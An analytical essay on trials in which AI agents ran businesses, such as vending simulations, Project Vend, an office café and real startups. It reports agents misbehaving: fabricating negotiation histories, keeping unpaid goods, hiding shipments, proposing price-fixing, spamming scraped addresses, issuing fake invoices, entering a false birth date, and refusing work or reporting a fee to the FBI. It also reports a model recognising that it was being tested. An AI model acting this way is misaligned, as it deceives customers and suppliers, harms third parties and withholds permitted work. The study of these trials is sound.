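Upwork advertises this as an increase of "up to 70%", which is GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points divided by its low starting score. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback, because the researchers didn't test retries without it. GPT-5 fixed 19.0% of the failed jobs it retried, about the same as its success rate on first attempts. If its failures were pure bad luck, retrying without feedback would have worked as well. But the failed jobs were probably harder than average, so this comparison probably understates how much the feedback helped.

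The scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2025 and had no web access. One of the sample jobs was to copy a list of banks from a website. The criteria can also differ from what a client wants. In another sample job, the client promised to supply the topic of a medical blog post later, but the criteria include one exact title.

Yi and colleagues also give a formula under which human help is worth its cost when the job's value exceeds the extra cost divided by the increase in the success rate. If a freelancer's feedback cost an average of $10 per job (an invented figure), GPT-5's 14-point gain would justify it only on jobs worth more than about $71. On jobs worth less, the agent would do better to work alone and accept more failures, unless the bad reviews lost it more money than the feedback would have cost.

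## Trials in which agents ran a business

Some researchers have tested income directly, by giving an agent money and a business to run. These trials include work that the benchmarks leave out, such as finding customers and deciding what to sell. But even a profitable business may not show that the agent could support itself. That depends on the answers to four questions:

- Did the accounts include the cost of running the model?
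- Did people supply the bank account, the premises or the customers, or step in when something went wrong?
- Did customers want the product, or were they curious about the experiment?
- Did they get what they paid for?

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, began with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine, and charged it $2 a day. The agent looked up popular products, ordered them from wholesalers by email and set the prices. A second agent stood in for a human worker who fills the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula calculated daily sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather and the day of the week.

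A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours for comparison.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
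| Human | $844 | One run only |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Net worth makes these agents look more self-sufficient than they were, because it includes unsold stock, which they couldn't use to pay a server bill. In the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one agent ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. The agent with the highest net worth kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storage.

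The score also excludes the cost of running the model. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, which would cost about $100 at Claude Opus 5.5's current price for uncached input. That is slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's average gain of $94.

### How a late delivery could end a run

All the models had runs that went badly wrong, usually for the same trivial reason. The agent received an email with an expected delivery date and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. The goods often came later in the day, so the agent's attempt to restock the machine produced an error. The agents treated the error as a crisis instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have, and few recovered.

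In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued to be charged, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. An agent using o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action instead of calling the tool that would carry it out.

Running out of memory doesn't explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models the day memory filled up correlated only weakly with the day sales stopped (0.167). GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Backlund and Petersson conclude that the agents typically misjudged the state of their business and then tried to solve the wrong problem. A supervisor who checked once a day could have corrected the mistake about deliveries in one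 sentence.

### Higher scores and suspicious agents

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores agents only on their bank balance. It also adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

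This version may charge the agent for some of its model use. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens among the agent's instructions, twice the real price of GPT-6 Astra's output. Andon Labs puts output at 60 to 100 million tokens per run, so the charge would be $6,000 to $10,000. Agents that ended the year with $8,000 would then have made at least $13,500 before paying for tokens. It seems more likely, though, that the token count includes input, because 100 million output tokens would mean about 17,000 in each of 6,000 messages.

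Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper how the simulated customers work. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore reflect how it behaves in a test more than how it would run a shop.

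Some agents also behaved in ways that could ruin a real business. Opus 5.5 made up price histories when negotiating, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers. Real suppliers might stop delivering to such a customer. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a version where agents compete on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals, although price-fixing is illegal, and soon sold below it.

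*AutoVend* (2026) lists five newer simulations, four of online shops and one of a supermarket. None can show whether real people would buy from an agent.

### Project Vend and its customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the company's chat system, while people handled the physical work.

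The trial lasted a month, according to Al-Sibai in the online magazine *Futurism*, and Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although the agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests.

The customers worked for the company that had made the model, and some tried to trick it. Customers' curiosity about an experiment usually inflates a shop's income, but here it also led to losses that would have been less likely in an ordinary shop.

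For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. In its December 2025 report, Anthropic said loss-making weeks had been "largely eliminated". The Decoder describes the business as profitable but notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors.

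Anthropic kept changing the setup, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from better models. The changes were also a form of human help, because people watched the agent fail and then rebuilt its scaffold. An unsupervised agent would have had to do that itself.

A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much worse. It started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that its purchases, which included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, ruined the business.

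### A café with sales but no published profit

Andon Labs has since given agents larger premises to run. It leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. Another agent, Luna, manages a shop with a three-year lease and human employees. Both agents began with premises that a company had rented for them.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on the café in May, about two weeks after it opened. Distill Intelligence, a website that collects company news, puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor without stating the period. Sales don't show whether the café covered the cost of its ingredients, rent, staff and the model. Mona also hosted events about AI agents and lost money on one in return for publicity. Some of its income therefore probably came from people interested in the experiment, who wouldn't visit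 an AI-run café if such cafés were common.

Andon Labs has reasons to keep such businesses open even at a loss. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes turning the businesses' operating histories into repeatable tests for AI models.

### Agents with real money and no customers

Bottleneck Labs gave agents computers and real money but left them to find their own customers. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. It had $350, an email address, its own computer and unlimited tokens. Saul made some useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

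Saul's balance fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs reports a loss of $447. The other $347.50 presumably went to tokens, since Saul used 320.7 million input tokens alone. If so, the model cost three and a half times as much as everything Saul bought.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a longer trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on tokens, and earned nothing. Nearly all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

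Some of the agents that stayed active did harm. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it began invoicing strangers for work it hadn't done. The agents' fake invoices totaled $12,431. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all immediately, but if a few recipients had paid, the trial would have recorded revenue. Anyone reporting that an agent "made money" should therefore also state what the customers received.

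The benchmark ClawWork pays agents for completing GDPval tasks and charges them for the tokens they use. It therefore counts the cost of running the model but doesn't require agents to find customers.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, is the most informative test so far of whether agents can find paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses of their own design. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

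In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, which ruled out the spam of the earlier trial. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

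| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. Astra ranked first because it spent the least. According to Andon Labs' comments in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and based this more on pessimism than on data. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally.

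Fable 5.2, a more active agent, ran five businesses that took in $698 but lost $1,013 overall. They must have spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Its business selling printed funeral programmes charged higher prices and took in $338 from two orders, but it still lost money because it spent about $841.

Every sale came through Google Ads, so the customers were probably people looking for the product rather than followers of the experiment. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's adverts bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same spending and average price, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and the five businesses together would have lost only about $70 if the extra orders cost nothing to deliver.

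These results exclude the cost of the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial used an average of $400 in tokens each. At the same hourly rate, the models for the 15 businesses would have cost about $6,400, more than twice the reported losses. The true figure could be quite different, because the trials used different models and many of Bottleneck Labs' agents were idle.

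The agents also handled identity checks and legal terms differently. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and filed 21 requests for human help, although Faisal writes that the rules allowed none. Neon did some tasks itself that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Fable 5.2 refused to do that, calling it "a false statement about identity", so an agent that won't give false details may need a person to open an account.

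### A business plan that never met a customer

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about parks and water projects before those projects went out to bid. The model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and designed the pricing and marketing.

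Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return, so he stopped the experiment before launch and it earned no revenue. Fable 5.2 put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%.

Mollick suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt at the business. At $54 an hour, the average value of work in GDPval, three hours a week would cost about $8,400 a year, or 42% of the $20,000 target.

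### Profits came where customers were already waiting

The real trials with published results differ most in who found the customers.

| Trial | Length and starting money | Result | Cost of the model | Source of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | One month | Loss | Not reported | Staff in the same office |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Few loss-making weeks | Not reported | Mainly staff in the same offices |
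| Saul | 24 hours, $350 | $447 loss | Apparently included | Agent had to find them |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven models | 72 hours, $300 each | About $3,200 loss in total | Included | Agents had to find them |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours, $1,000 each | $2,742 loss in total | Left out | Agents found them through adverts |

The second phase of Project Vend is the only one of these trials with mostly profitable weeks. As in the profitable runs of Vending-Bench, someone else had chosen the business and put the machine where people would buy from it, and the agents mostly resold goods that other companies had made. They needed to buy cheaply, set sensible prices and keep the machine full, but their income didn't depend on the quality of their own writing, code or design. These successes therefore provide little evidence that an agent could support itself with the kind of work in SWE-Lancer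 or the Remote Labor Index.

The 23 agent-run businesses that had to find their own customers took in a total of $826, and none made a profit. Finding customers is also an obstacle for a new freelancer with no reviews on Upwork.

The comparison is unfair to these agents in one respect, because they ran their businesses for between one day and 77 hours. Many businesses run by people would also lose money that early, when they have to pay for adverts and have no returning customers. Project Vend lost money in its first month too. Running the 15 businesses for several months, with the cost of tokens charged to each account, would show whether the agents could turn early sales into a steady income.
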